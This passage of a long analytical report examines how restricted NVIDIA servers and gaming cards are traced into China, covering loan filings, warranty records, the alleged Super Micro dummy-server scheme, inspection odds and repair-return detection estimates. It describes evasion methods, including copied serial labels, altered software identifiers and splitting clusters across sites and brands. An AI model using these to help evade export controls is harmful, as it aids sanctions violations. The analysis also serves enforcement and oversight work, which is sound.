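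One entry for 128 servers listed eight processors per server, or 1,024 in all, with a total computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). That is about 0.97 petaflops per chip. NVIDIA rates three of its Hopper chips, the H100, H200 and H800, at about 0.99 petaflops each for 16-bit arithmetic, so these were quite possibly Hopper chips. The figure can't distinguish between the three models, and NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with the first American restrictions on sales to China. Whether supplying the servers broke any rule would depend on which chip they had and when they were shipped.

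| Holder | Equipment | Details in the records | Traced as far as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 NVL72 rack | Serial number, site | Maker, model, first country |
| Shanghai Kezhan | One GB200 server | Description, site | Type of server |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 H200 servers | Model names, site | Probable maker |
| Shanghai Longjie | Servers with Hopper chips | Not reported in detail | Super Micro and Dell, by a method not explained |
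| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers | Value; chip count and computing power for one batch | Perhaps Hopper, for one batch |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | 252 computing modules | Value of the loan, no site | Nothing further |

Serial numbers would also help with counting. Two of the Century Litong entries cover 128 servers each, one valued at up to $450,000 per server and the other at $57 million in total, or about $445,000 per server. They may well be separate batches of the same product, and Reuters treats them as different transactions. But the registry's values cover equipment under financing arrangements, and a company can refinance equipment it already has, so two entries do not necessarily represent two purchases. An outsider who has only the quantity and price would find it hard to tell whether they do. If both entries listed serial numbers, anyone could check whether the numbers overlapped.

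### Which details a look-up page should show

Bloomberg reported only two details from the warranty database, the maker and the model name. The model name is enough to raise suspicion about a Blackwell rack in China, because shipping one there has always required a licence.

A model name is less useful for older chips because it doesn't show when they were bought. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted NVIDIA chips through local resellers after Washington tightened its rules in November 2023. The chips were in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules changed. Shipping dates might have settled that question.

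If a public warranty page gives the date a server's warranty expires, an investigator can use it to estimate when the server shipped. A server with three years of cover ending in March 2026 probably shipped around March 2023, months before the rules tightened, so a Chinese owner might have acquired it lawfully. If the same cover ends in March 2027, the server probably shipped after the change. The estimate can be wrong if the warranty started at installation or the customer bought extra years.

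If a serial-number lookup page had shown the first destination, Bloomberg could have learned about Malaysia without Gigabyte's help. Makers are unlikely to publish customers' names, because competitors could collect serial numbers from photographs and look up who bought what. The country is less sensitive, and publishing it would let a journalist, a bank or a second-hand buyer notice that a server on offer in Shanghai had been sold in Malaysia, without needing to know who first bought it.

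### Who can follow the rack after the first sale

Other companies in the server business told 聯合新聞網 privately that NVIDIA was in the best position to trace a resold machine. One said that server makers pass their customers' details to NVIDIA, which decides who goes on its approved list and who gets supplied first. If so, NVIDIA may have the name that Gigabyte withheld. However, the list shows only where hardware was supposed to go, and the rack's first buyer may have been on it. The server makers also benefit if NVIDIA is held responsible for tracing. NVIDIA did not respond to Bloomberg's questions for its story.

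Gigabyte relies on checks before delivery and on customers' signed promises not to send equipment to prohibited regions. It says it will halt shipments to the Malaysian customer if it finds a breach. Since early 2026 it has also used a system to trace a customer's shareholders through three or four layers of ownership. According to 聯合新聞網's *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海 技嘉：GB300出口符規定*, the company also asks data centres for details of the customers who rent their computing power and sends engineers to assess sites. An engineer's sighting of the rack in Malaysia would be better evidence of its location than any warranty entry, but only for the day of the visit. Gigabyte shipped the sample unit before it introduced the new system, so the case does not show whether these checks work.

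### What the filings leave out

The filings cover only equipment that somebody pledged or leased, so they omit hardware bought with cash or with loans secured by something else. Bloomberg called the hardware it found a fraction of what the site's operators would need. Local media say the project is designed for up to 800,000 servers, but it is unclear how many are running or which chips they use. The filings can't show whether the site has one such rack or hundreds.

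Still, the filings can cover owners of smuggled racks whom repair records miss, because those owners may want to borrow against such expensive machines. The lender has reason to describe the collateral precisely, since a serial number helps it prove later which rack it has a claim on. The borrower here needed the money more than it feared attention, or perhaps did not expect foreign journalists to read the filing. After a story like Bloomberg's, borrowers and lenders may describe their collateral more vaguely, as they did with the 252 modules.

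Gaming cards are unlikely to be found this way, because a reporter needs a document with the serial number. One GB300 rack could secure a $14 million loan, so the bank had reason to record it individually. A lender that financed 500 gaming cards would have much less reason to list each one, and would probably record the model, quantity and total value.

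## Copied serial labels and the Super Micro case

Gigabyte's spokesman argued that a serial number in a loan filing did not prove that the rack was in Shanghai. Server makers and American officials have checked serial numbers on the machines themselves to find out whether customers still have the AI servers they bought. Such a check seems like much better evidence than a filing, but people can copy a label or move it to another machine, and smugglers have reportedly done both.

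### Spot checks in Southeast Asia

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the US Commerce Department had asked NVIDIA how its products had ended up in China over the previous year. According to Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up*, a reprint of a Reuters story, NVIDIA then asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* explains that NVIDIA doesn't usually sell its chips directly to the companies that run them. The checks were meant to confirm that customers still had their servers.

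A server maker's shipment list shows which serial numbers should be at a site. A person close to Super Micro told The Information that some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached the copies to other servers they had access to. Quartz adds that they did this when they expected an inspection.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys 100 servers, sends 60 of them to China, and puts copies of their serial labels on 60 other machines. An inspector who later checks the serial numbers will find all 100 and report that nothing is missing. The shipment list and the inspector's notes will both be accurate, but they won't show the substitution.

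Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that Super Micro's recent inspections had not caught them. They spoke anonymously, and smugglers who had been caught were probably less likely to give interviews, so their accounts don't show how often the checks failed. Dell and Super Micro said they act against partners or third parties who break export rules, and NVIDIA said grey-market resales would be a burden on its business. None of the statements that Reuters and Quartz quoted addressed the copied serial numbers.

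### Dummy servers in a warehouse

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people associated with Super Micro. Wally Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Steven Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The account below consists of allegations and comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

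Prosecutors allege that the three men had a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwanese facilities to Company-1, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

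Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported that Company-1 was based in Bangkok and that people familiar with the matter named Alibaba as one of several end customers. Alibaba has denied receiving the banned hardware. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* names the Bangkok company as OBON.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

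For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Prosecutors say they staged thousands in all. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, one auditor was allegedly away at entertainment paid for by Company-1, and Sun sent him photos and videos of the dummies. In December 2025, before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly removing labels and serial number stickers and attaching them to dummy servers and their boxes.

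A Reuters story by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis and several later reports say those labels had been on the real servers, but the Justice Department does not say so outright. If the labels were genuine, an inspector checking them for signs of forgery would have found nothing wrong.

It isn't publicly known whether the dummies deceived the Commerce Department's officer. TechRadar points out that the indictment does not explain how officials carry out a physical inspection, so it is unclear whether anyone tried to switch a server on. The evidence prosecutors have described consists of camera footage, photographs and messages between the participants. Nothing they have published suggests that a serial number exposed the scheme.

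### Pleas and trial dates

| Defendant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willy Sun | Pleaded guilty in October; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Wally Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; on bail; trial reportedly moved to March 2027 |
| Steven Chang | Fugitive, according to reports in October |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, which The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the plea was part of an agreement with prosecutors, but the terms of any cooperation are not public. The reports do not say which facts he admitted in court, so it is uncertain whether he has confirmed the account of the labels. His plea proves nothing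 against Liaw, whose case no jury has yet heard.

The trial date is less certain. Tom's Hardware gave it as 2 November, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, wrote later in October that the trial had moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro that might matter to the defence. Patel's article circulated as a repost on a forum, and the court's calendar would be a better source.

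Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its chief executive says the defendants deceived the company too. On 13 November Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was also investigating Super Micro and complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive.

### How much a matching label proves

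A matching label shows that a sticker with the right number is at the site. The more often people who divert servers can produce such a sticker, the weaker the evidence that the server itself is there.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer has diverted its servers, and that 99% of honest customers pass a label check. If only 10% of diverters pass, because most have nothing to show, a pass lowers the official's estimate to about 1%. If diverters prepare for inspections and 80% of them pass, the estimate falls only to about 8%. A failed check is still informative in the second case, since it raises the estimate to about 69%. (The rates are invented.)

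Label checks can therefore still catch careless diverters, but a pass does not prove that the servers are there, particularly when the customer knew the date of the visit.

### One serial number in two places

Copying a label creates a risk for the smuggler, because the same serial number can turn up twice. If an auditor photographs a server's label in Johor on Monday and a dealer in Shenzhen advertises a server with the same number on Tuesday, somebody has very probably copied the label. The alternatives are a misread digit, an old photograph in the advertisement or a very fast delivery. Unlike a single match, a duplicate like this is strong evidence of fraud.

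Two sightings of the same serial number don't show which machine is the real one or who made the copy, since the dealer may have bought the server in good faith. If the sightings are six months apart, the simplest explanation is that the server moved. That may be diversion, but it involves no false label.

The Shanghai rack could produce such a conflict. Gigabyte has asked its Malaysian customer for proof. If the customer sent a photograph of the label on a rack in Malaysia, two companies would be claiming the same serial number, and someone would have to examine the hardware.

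Duplicate serial numbers are hard to find because different parties usually hold the records that would reveal them. A server maker has its own audit notes, but it doesn't see the customer lists of repair shops in Shenzhen, and few people search Chinese loan filings. Moving the original label instead of copying it creates no duplicate. The real server is left without a sticker, and its number turns up again only if someone reads it from the machine's software or finds it on paperwork.

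Board partners could look for duplicate serial numbers among consumer cards, although the results would be harder to interpret. When a second-hand owner registers an EVGA card, the same serial number can appear under two names without any fraud. Online sellers also post photographs of boxes, so a stranger can copy a number and try to claim someone else's warranty. The clearest evidence would be two cards with the same number arriving at the repair centre, because staff could examine both. A partner that kept factory records of each card's configuration, as ZOTAC's American branch seems to, might be able to tell which was genuine.

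### Reading the number from a running machine

An inspector can also switch the server on and read its serial number through the driver or the server's separate management controller. This would have exposed the alleged dummies, because they did not work. It would also expose a working server with a copied sticker, if the software reported that server's own number.

The Information reported that in some cases smugglers had altered the serial numbers in the servers' operating system. The Information didn't explain what they changed, so it is unclear whether the number stored in the hardware changed, or only the number shown on screen. Either way, an inspector who reads the number on the customer's computer depends on software that the customer controls.

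Using the management controller avoids the operating system, but the customer normally administers both. The controller's software can also have flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in controller software used in data centres, and nine working exploits they wrote. They were concerned with intruders rather than owners who falsify serial numbers, but a controller that someone has tampered with is an unreliable source for its own identity.

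The table shows which deceptions each check should detect, assuming that an honest inspector carries it out in person.

| Check | Non-working replica with a genuine label | Different working server with a copied label | Different working server with copied label and altered software number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Switch the machine on | Detected | Missed | Missed |
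| Read the number through software | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Time a standard computation | Detected | Detected if the server is a slower model | Detected if the server is a slower model |
| Compare all GPU identifiers with factory records | Detected | Detected | Detected unless every identifier was altered |

The last check works only if the server maker recorded each GPU's identifiers before shipment. A server with eight GPUs has eight UUIDs as well as its own serial number, so a smuggler would have to alter nine values consistently. It is not known whether Super Micro keeps such a list or whether its inspectors would have used one. Even a complete match is reliable only if the software reports the true identifiers, a weakness that designers of location verification also have to address.

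The timing of a computation is harder to fake than a serial label, because a slow chip can't finish as quickly as a fast one. A timing test would show that the customer had hardware of roughly the right speed, which would help rule out an empty case. But it can't distinguish the server on the shipment list from an identical one borrowed for the day.

### The boxes at Megaspeed

None of the software checks works on a server still in its box. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that data centres often keep computers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up. He was explaining why NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the cloud company that Alice Huang used to control.

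According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), the Commerce Department requested records in May 2025, and NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sale list that June. Site visits in Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion, but some boxed equipment remained uninspected. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, Huang describes the turning point: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes".

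It matters more that inspectors can choose which boxes to open than that they open every one. If 200 of 1,000 boxes contain dummies, an inspector who opens twenty at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only fifty contain dummies, the chance is still nearly two in three. If the customer chooses the twenty, the chance can fall to zero, however carefully the inspector examines them.

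A refusal is evidence of diversion but not proof, because an honest data-centre operator might refuse if the boxes belong to a tenant or if opening and resealing them would take days of work. Customers with missing servers have a much stronger reason to refuse. If they were ten times as likely to refuse as honest customers, a refusal would raise an initial 10% probability of diversion to about 53%. That would be enough to stop selling to the customer, but far too little for a conviction.

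Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, which obviously weakens his account. He also said that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the list. Lawmakers say that Huang portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance but that Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

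NVIDIA may not have cut off Megaspeed's supply by ending sales to it. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that the company imported that much NVIDIA hardware after the cutoff. The imports could have come from server makers or from earlier orders. NVIDIA also lost some leverage by stopping sales, because a customer that expects no further deliveries has less reason to let inspectors in.

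Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA had since extended its checks by drawing up a list of approved customers and, at the White House's urging, sending staff to data centres. The same month, Taiwanese authorities detained an NVIDIA employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents. The case against him is unproven, but together with the allegations about Super Micro's auditors, it suggests that inspectors also need to be checked.

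### Comparing purchases with electricity

According to Engadget, officials told Bloomberg that NVIDIA should have noticed a warning sign that did not depend on labels: OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for the servers it bought. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a server with eight GPUs costs about $300,000 and draws 10 to 12 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, which would draw 83 to 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. If each server cost more, there would be fewer of them and they would probably draw less power in total, but still far more than a new company could use unnoticed.

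NVIDIA rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity, not a "red flag", and that companies can use servers as collateral to raise money for data-centre space. A buyer may order hardware before its building is ready, but that explanation becomes harder to believe as months pass without a building. An auditor can check it with the landlord or the electricity supplier. The false leases that prosecutors describe would have convinced only an auditor who contacted neither.

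## Would a hidden cluster of consumer cards show up? A worked estimate

Checking a buyer's electricity supply works when somebody already suspects the buyer. A company could buy the gaming cards for a cluster from dozens of shops, none of which would have a reason to ask about its building. Its broken cards might still attract attention. Suppose a board partner counts repair returns by the sender's address and looks into every address that sends five or more in a year. The partner's chance of noticing the cluster depends on how many cards the site has, how often they fail, and what the owner does with the broken ones.

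### Expected claims from one site

The number of claims that the partner should expect to connect to the site each year is n × f × c × a, where:

- n is the number of the partner's cards at the site
- f is the share of cards that develop a fault in a year
- c is the share of faults that the owner claims from the partner directly
- a is the share of those claims that give the site's real address.

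At a site with 2,000 cards and an annual fault rate of 2%, 40 cards would fail in a year. If the owner claims for half of them (c = 0.5) and half of those claims carry the real address (a = 0.5), there would be 20 claims, ten of them with the real address. All four inputs are illustrative, and no public source seems to measure c or a for companies that own hundreds of gaming cards.

The actual number will vary around ten from year to year. If faults occur independently, the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k claims is then λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the expected number. For λ = 10, the probability of four or fewer claims is about 3%, so the site has about a 97% chance of sending five or more and being flagged.

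If the owner claims for only one fault in twenty, c is 0.05 and the expected number falls to one claim a year. The chance of five or more claims is then about 0.4%. The cards and their faults are the same in both cases, but a tenfold drop in how often the owner contacts the partner makes detection very unlikely instead of almost certain.

### Fault rates and site size

The 2% fault rate is the highest of three based on figures from Puget Systems and Digitec Galaxus, and the middle one is 0.5%. The table gives the chance of five or more visible claims in a year at each rate, with c and a still at 0.5.

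| Cards at the site | Fault rate 0.1% | Fault rate 0.5% | Fault rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Almost none | 0.05% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.02% | 11% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 99.5% | Almost certain |

At the middle rate, the partner would probably miss the 2,000-card site. For a 90% chance of detection, a site would need to produce an average of about eight visible claims a year, which takes 6,400 cards at the middle rate and 1,600 at the high one. If the owner claims for only one fault in twenty, those numbers rise to 64,000 and 16,000.

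Real sites can be much smaller. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from an American research group that investigates illicit trade, lists a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for ten RTX 4090 gaming cards and two A800 data-centre GPUs, to be used for remote control of a container terminal. The university had not yet awarded the contract. Even at the high fault rate, ten cards would produce one visible claim every twenty years, which is much longer than any warranty would last. A tender for a computing centre in Urumqi, in western China, planned for 12,000 RTX 4090s. At the middle rate, a site that size would produce fifteen visible claims a year, but the United States restricts exports of the RTX 4090 to China, so the owner may be unable to claim and c may be close to zero.

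Cards that run day and night in racks may fail more often than these rates suggest, and Digitec Galaxus's figures leave out faults for which owners never made a warranty claim.

The partner could count returns over three years instead of one. At the middle rate, the 2,000-card site would send 7.5 visible claims on average, and the chance of at least five would rise from 11% to 87%. But a small repair business that sends in two cards a year would also reach that threshold within three years, so the partner would have more addresses to look into.

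### Splitting the cards

The estimate so far assumes that all 2,000 cards came from one partner. A buyer who takes whichever brand is cheapest that week will end up with cards from several partners, and each partner will see only the claims on its own cards. The table splits the original ten visible claims evenly among the partners.

| Board partners | Expected claims at each | Chance that a given partner sees five or more | Chance that at least one does |
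|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 5 | 56% | 81% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 11% | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4% | 4% |

If the partners pooled their returns by address, the chance would go back to 97% however many brands the buyer had mixed. But they are competitors, and no such arrangement seems to exist. They would also have to recognise that "Unit 4, Harbour Road" and "4 Harbour Rd, Building B" are the same place.

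Splitting the cards among sites has an even larger effect. Suppose an AI developer trying to avoid notice has 20,000 cards from one partner, with the same inputs as in the first example. If it puts them in ten sites of 2,000, the partner should expect to flag nearly all ten. If it uses a hundred sites of 200, each site sends about one visible claim a year, which looks like a claim from a gamer. The partner still receives about a hundred claims in total, but the chance that any site sends five or more is about 31%.

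### Owners who decide once

The formula assumes that the owner decides independently for each faulty card whether to claim and which address to give. A company is more likely to have a policy. For example, half of all owners might claim for every fault and half for none. Half might always give the site's address, while the rest always give the address of an office or a forwarding company.

The averages of c and a are both still 0.5, and the expected number of visible claims per site is still ten. But a quarter of the sites now send about forty claims with the real address, and the rest send none. The partner therefore detects 25% of the sites instead of 97%.

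When few owners claim, the same change helps the partner find more sites. If 5% of owners claim for everything and half of those give the real address, the partner finds 2.5% of sites, compared with 0.4% when every owner claims for one fault in twenty. These would be the least secretive sites, since an owner who is hiding a cluster would presumably never claim.

Faults can also cluster, because one bad batch of fans or one power surge may break a dozen cards in a week. Clustering makes a site more likely to pass five claims in a bad year and less likely in a normal one. This matters most for sites that expect only one or two claims a year, where the Poisson figure is probably too low.

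### Shops that look like clusters

Besides finding the site, the partner has to tell it apart from everyone else who sends in several cards. Shops forward their customers' returns, independent repairers send in cards they cannot fix, and system builders return parts that fail in testing.

Suppose there are twenty hidden sites and the partner flags all of them, along with 10,000 such businesses that each send it five or more cards a year. The list then has 10,020 addresses, about 0.2% of them hidden sites. An investigator who visited 100 addresses on the list at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of reaching a hidden site. If owners follow the all-or-nothing policies described above, the partner would flag only five of the twenty, and their share of the list would drop to about 0.05%.

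Raising the threshold doesn't help much. If the partner looked only at addresses with fifteen or more returns, a site that averages ten would have about an 8% chance of appearing in a given year, and the largest shops would all still be on the list.

Some companies openly run racks of gaming cards, so a correct match may not be a hidden cluster. Shanghai Metals Market's price report *Monthly rental of Atlas 300V full system in South China* lists a server of RTX 4090s at 7,000 yuan (about $1,000) a month. If such a rental company sends in eight cards a year from its data centre, the partner has found a real group of GPUs, but one that anyone could have found by asking for a quote. Universities, animation studios and internet cafés can also own large numbers of identical cards.

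### Fields that could narrow the list

The repair file contains more than a count of returns, and the table lists what a partner might expect from each kind of sender. These are guesses about typical behaviour, since nobody appears to have published a comparison.

| Field | Shop or repairer | Cluster | Others who may resemble a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mix | Many models of different ages | One or two models | An internet café, or a shop after a large sale |
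| Fault type | Mixed, including broken display outputs and damage from fitting | Worn fans, overheating, memory errors | A cryptocurrency miner |
| Purchase dates | Spread out, with receipts in many names | A few dates, perhaps one invoice | A school or system builder that bought in bulk |

Fault type is probably the weakest of the three. A cluster owner would rarely notice a dead display output, because most of the cards have no monitor plugged in, so several claims for that fault would suggest a shop. But worn fans are common in five-year-old gaming PCs as well as in clusters, and the sender can describe the fault vaguely.

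Keeping only the addresses that return a single card model can shorten the list much further. Suppose each of the 10,000 shops and repairers sends exactly five cards, and the partner's returns divide evenly among five models. If the models of the cards a shop sends are independent, the chance that all five match is 5 × 0.2^5, or 0.16%, so about sixteen shops and repairers would pass this test by chance. If every hidden site used a single model, all twenty would pass, and the list would shrink from 10,020 addresses to about 36, more than half of them hidden sites.

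The real result would be worse because returns from one shop are not independent. A shop that bought a pallet of one model at a discount will send back mostly that model, and a bad batch has the same effect. If 1% of the shops were like this, another hundred would pass the test, and hidden sites would make up about 15% of the list. The test would also miss a cluster with two models, so a partner might do better to rank addresses by how uniform their cards are than to require a perfect match.

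Receipts could then separate many of the remaining shops from the clusters. A shop that forwards five RTX 5090s usually forwards five customers' receipts, with different names and dates. Five cards on one invoice belong to one buyer, and consecutive serial numbers would also suggest a single buyer. The partner would still need a telephone call or a visit to tell miners, schools and rental companies from a hidden AI cluster.

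These tests all work only if the owner isn't trying to evade them. Someone who knew about them could return each faulty card through a different local shop, which costs little and also keeps the owner's address off the return.

### Measuring coverage with a second list

The estimate depends heavily on c and a, and the partner can't learn them from its own files, which cover only cards that came back. It needs a second list of cards, compiled without using its records, to check how many of those cards its records include.

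Registrations are the simplest case. Suppose somebody finds 1,000 of a partner's cards by other means, reads their serial numbers, and finds 100 of them in the registration file. That suggests about 10% of the partner's cards are registered. If the file holds 50,000 registrations, the number of cards in use should be about 50,000 ÷ 0.1, or 500,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

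If the 1,000 cards are a random sample, coverage is probably between about 8% and 12%, and the total between about 420,000 and 610,000 cards. The range is much wider if the cards come from a few places. For example, if they came from fifty sites with twenty cards each, and each owner had registered all of their cards or none, the sample would amount to only fifty independent observations. Five registered sites out of fifty are compatible with coverage from about 4% to 21%, and a total from about 230,000 to 1.2 million cards.

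A larger sample doesn't help if registered cards are more or less likely than others to be in it. Suppose they are twice as likely, perhaps because the sample comes from a forum for enthusiasts, who also tend to register their purchases. Then 10% of the sample will be registered when true coverage is 5.3%, and the real number of cards is 950,000, almost twice the estimate. If registered cards are half as likely to be in the sample, 10% in the sample means a true coverage of about 18%, and there are 275,000 cards.

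The sample can't distinguish these three cases, because each produces 100 matches out of 1,000. Somebody has to judge how the two lists came about. In a search for hidden clusters, there is reason to expect the lists to be connected, because an owner who avoids the partner's website probably avoids other kinds of attention too. Cards missing from one list would then tend to be missing from the other, and coverage would look better than it is.

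A third list can reveal part of the problem. If 10% of the cards in one sample are registered and 2% of those in another, at least one sample is unrepresentative, though the partner still won't know which.

### Lava's survey of exposed monitoring pages

In 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, compiled a list that might serve as a second sample. It drew the list from DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that data centres use to monitor their GPUs. The program publishes temperature, power use, errors and other measurements on a web page that the operator's other software reads. The page requires no password, and some operators leave it open to the internet.

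Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava's researchers found more than 2,000 servers with open pages in four scans between March and May 2026. The pages listed the exact model and UUID of over 12,000 different GPUs. These GPUs belonged to nearly 300 organisations and included consumer RTX 4090 and 5090 cards as well as data-centre GPUs.

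On 22 October, Lava published its findings on China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), it had identified 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs at internet addresses located in China:

| Type of GPU | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,156 | 24% |
| RTX 4090D, the version for the Chinese market | 160 | 3% |
| Blackwell models, including 32 B300s | 374 | 8% |
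| Others | 3,034 | 64% |

Lava warned that locating an internet address "is not definitive", because a proxy or similar service can route traffic through China while the hardware is in another country. It also warned that the finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred". An RTX 4090 in China could have arrived before the United States restricted the card in 2023.

The total for China is itself uncertain. Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security reported only 1,967 GPUs there, behind the United States with 5,274 and Romania with 2,054. Both articles put the worldwide total at just over 12,000, and Help Net Security gives the American share as 44%, so the total can't be much above 12,100. The American and Romanian figures plus 4,724 GPUs in China come to 12,052, which would leave at most about seventy for the rest of the world. The two figures for China therefore probably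 come from different counts. Lava may have scanned again or changed how it located addresses, but neither article explains the difference.

Press coverage claimed more than Lava did. Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, linked the 32 B300s to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier that Lava's post does not name. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* described the chips as reaching the company's server racks, but noted that Lava could not say exactly where they were. A carrier's network includes its customers' connections, so the servers may belong to someone other than China Telecom.

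### Matching the survey to warranty records

To use Lava's list as a second sample, a partner would have to find the 1,156 RTX 4090s in its own files. The sample output in NVIDIA's *DCGM-Exporter* documentation identifies each GPU by its UUID and includes no board serial number, so only a partner that had recorded both identifiers for each card could match the list to its warranty files.

If the partners did have such lists and made the comparison together, they would expect about 116 matches if 10% of RTX 4090s in use had been registered, and about 12 if 1% had. Either result would give a rough estimate of how often people who run gaming cards in servers register them. Nobody seems to have published that rate. If the cards came from five partners in equal numbers and each checked alone, a 1% registration rate would give each about two matches, too few to distinguish 1% from 0.3% or 3%.

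However, dividing 50,000 registrations by the resulting coverage would overestimate the number of cards in use. DCGM Exporter is a tool for data centres, so very few gamers' cards can appear in Lava's survey, but gamers probably make up most of the registration file. Registered cards are therefore less likely to be in the sample, which would make coverage look too low. The survey is better suited to estimating coverage among servers, provided that the partner counts only registrations from people who run servers.

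Even among servers, the survey over-represents careless operators, because someone who wanted to hide a cluster would presumably start by closing its monitoring page. The survey also includes rented machines. The largest group of hosts had links to Voltage Park, an American company that rents out GPUs, and Voltage Park said that its customers had set up all 71 of its exposed DCGM Exporter pages. The people who left those pages open were therefore not the ones who would register the hardware or send it for repair.

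The survey would be even less useful for measuring repair claims. At a fault rate of 2%, the 1,156 RTX 4090s would have about 23 faults a year, leading to about six visible claims if c and a are both 0.5. At the middle rate, the partners should expect between one and two. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when checked, so the sampled cards may fail less often than cards in a cluster that runs day and night.

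The survey may also be hard to repeat. Lava found a flaw in the monitoring program that let strangers crash it, and advised operators to keep these pages off the public internet. Operators who follow the advice won't appear in later scans, which would leave the most careless ones in the sample.

Public purchasing documents could provide another list. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese universities' acquisitions, among other evidence, to trace how restricted NVIDIA chips reach China. Its fact sheet lists the buyer, model and quantity for each purchase, so a partner would have to search its records for the buyer's name. That search may fail even when the card is in the records, because a supplier or repairer could have registered it. The list also leaves out private companies that publish no tenders.

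Cards seized by customs or the police would be closer to the ones an investigator cares about, and an officer can read the serial number from each label. If the authorities seized 1,000 gaming cards from hidden clusters and the partners found two of them in their repair files, that would be the first real evidence about how often such owners send cards back. Seized cards have their own bias, since they come from owners who got caught. If the authorities found a site through its repair returns, they could not use its cards to measure how often hidden sites return cards.

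## Mandatory chip registers and location reporting as alternatives

The chance of finding a hidden cluster through repair returns depends mostly on whether its owner contacts the maker. A government could remove that choice by requiring companies to report where GPUs go. It could build on the after-sale records that makers already keep, or set up a chip register, an official list of AI chips with their owners and locations. Owners or sellers would update the register at each transfer. The government could also use location verification, a technical check of where a chip is.

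### How far the law already goes

For after-sale records to serve as a system for locating GPUs, makers would have to learn about resales, check the addresses customers give, combine their files, and keep them for as long as the cards are in use. Investigators would also need the power to demand the data. US law covers some of this for restricted chips but very little for ordinary gaming cards.

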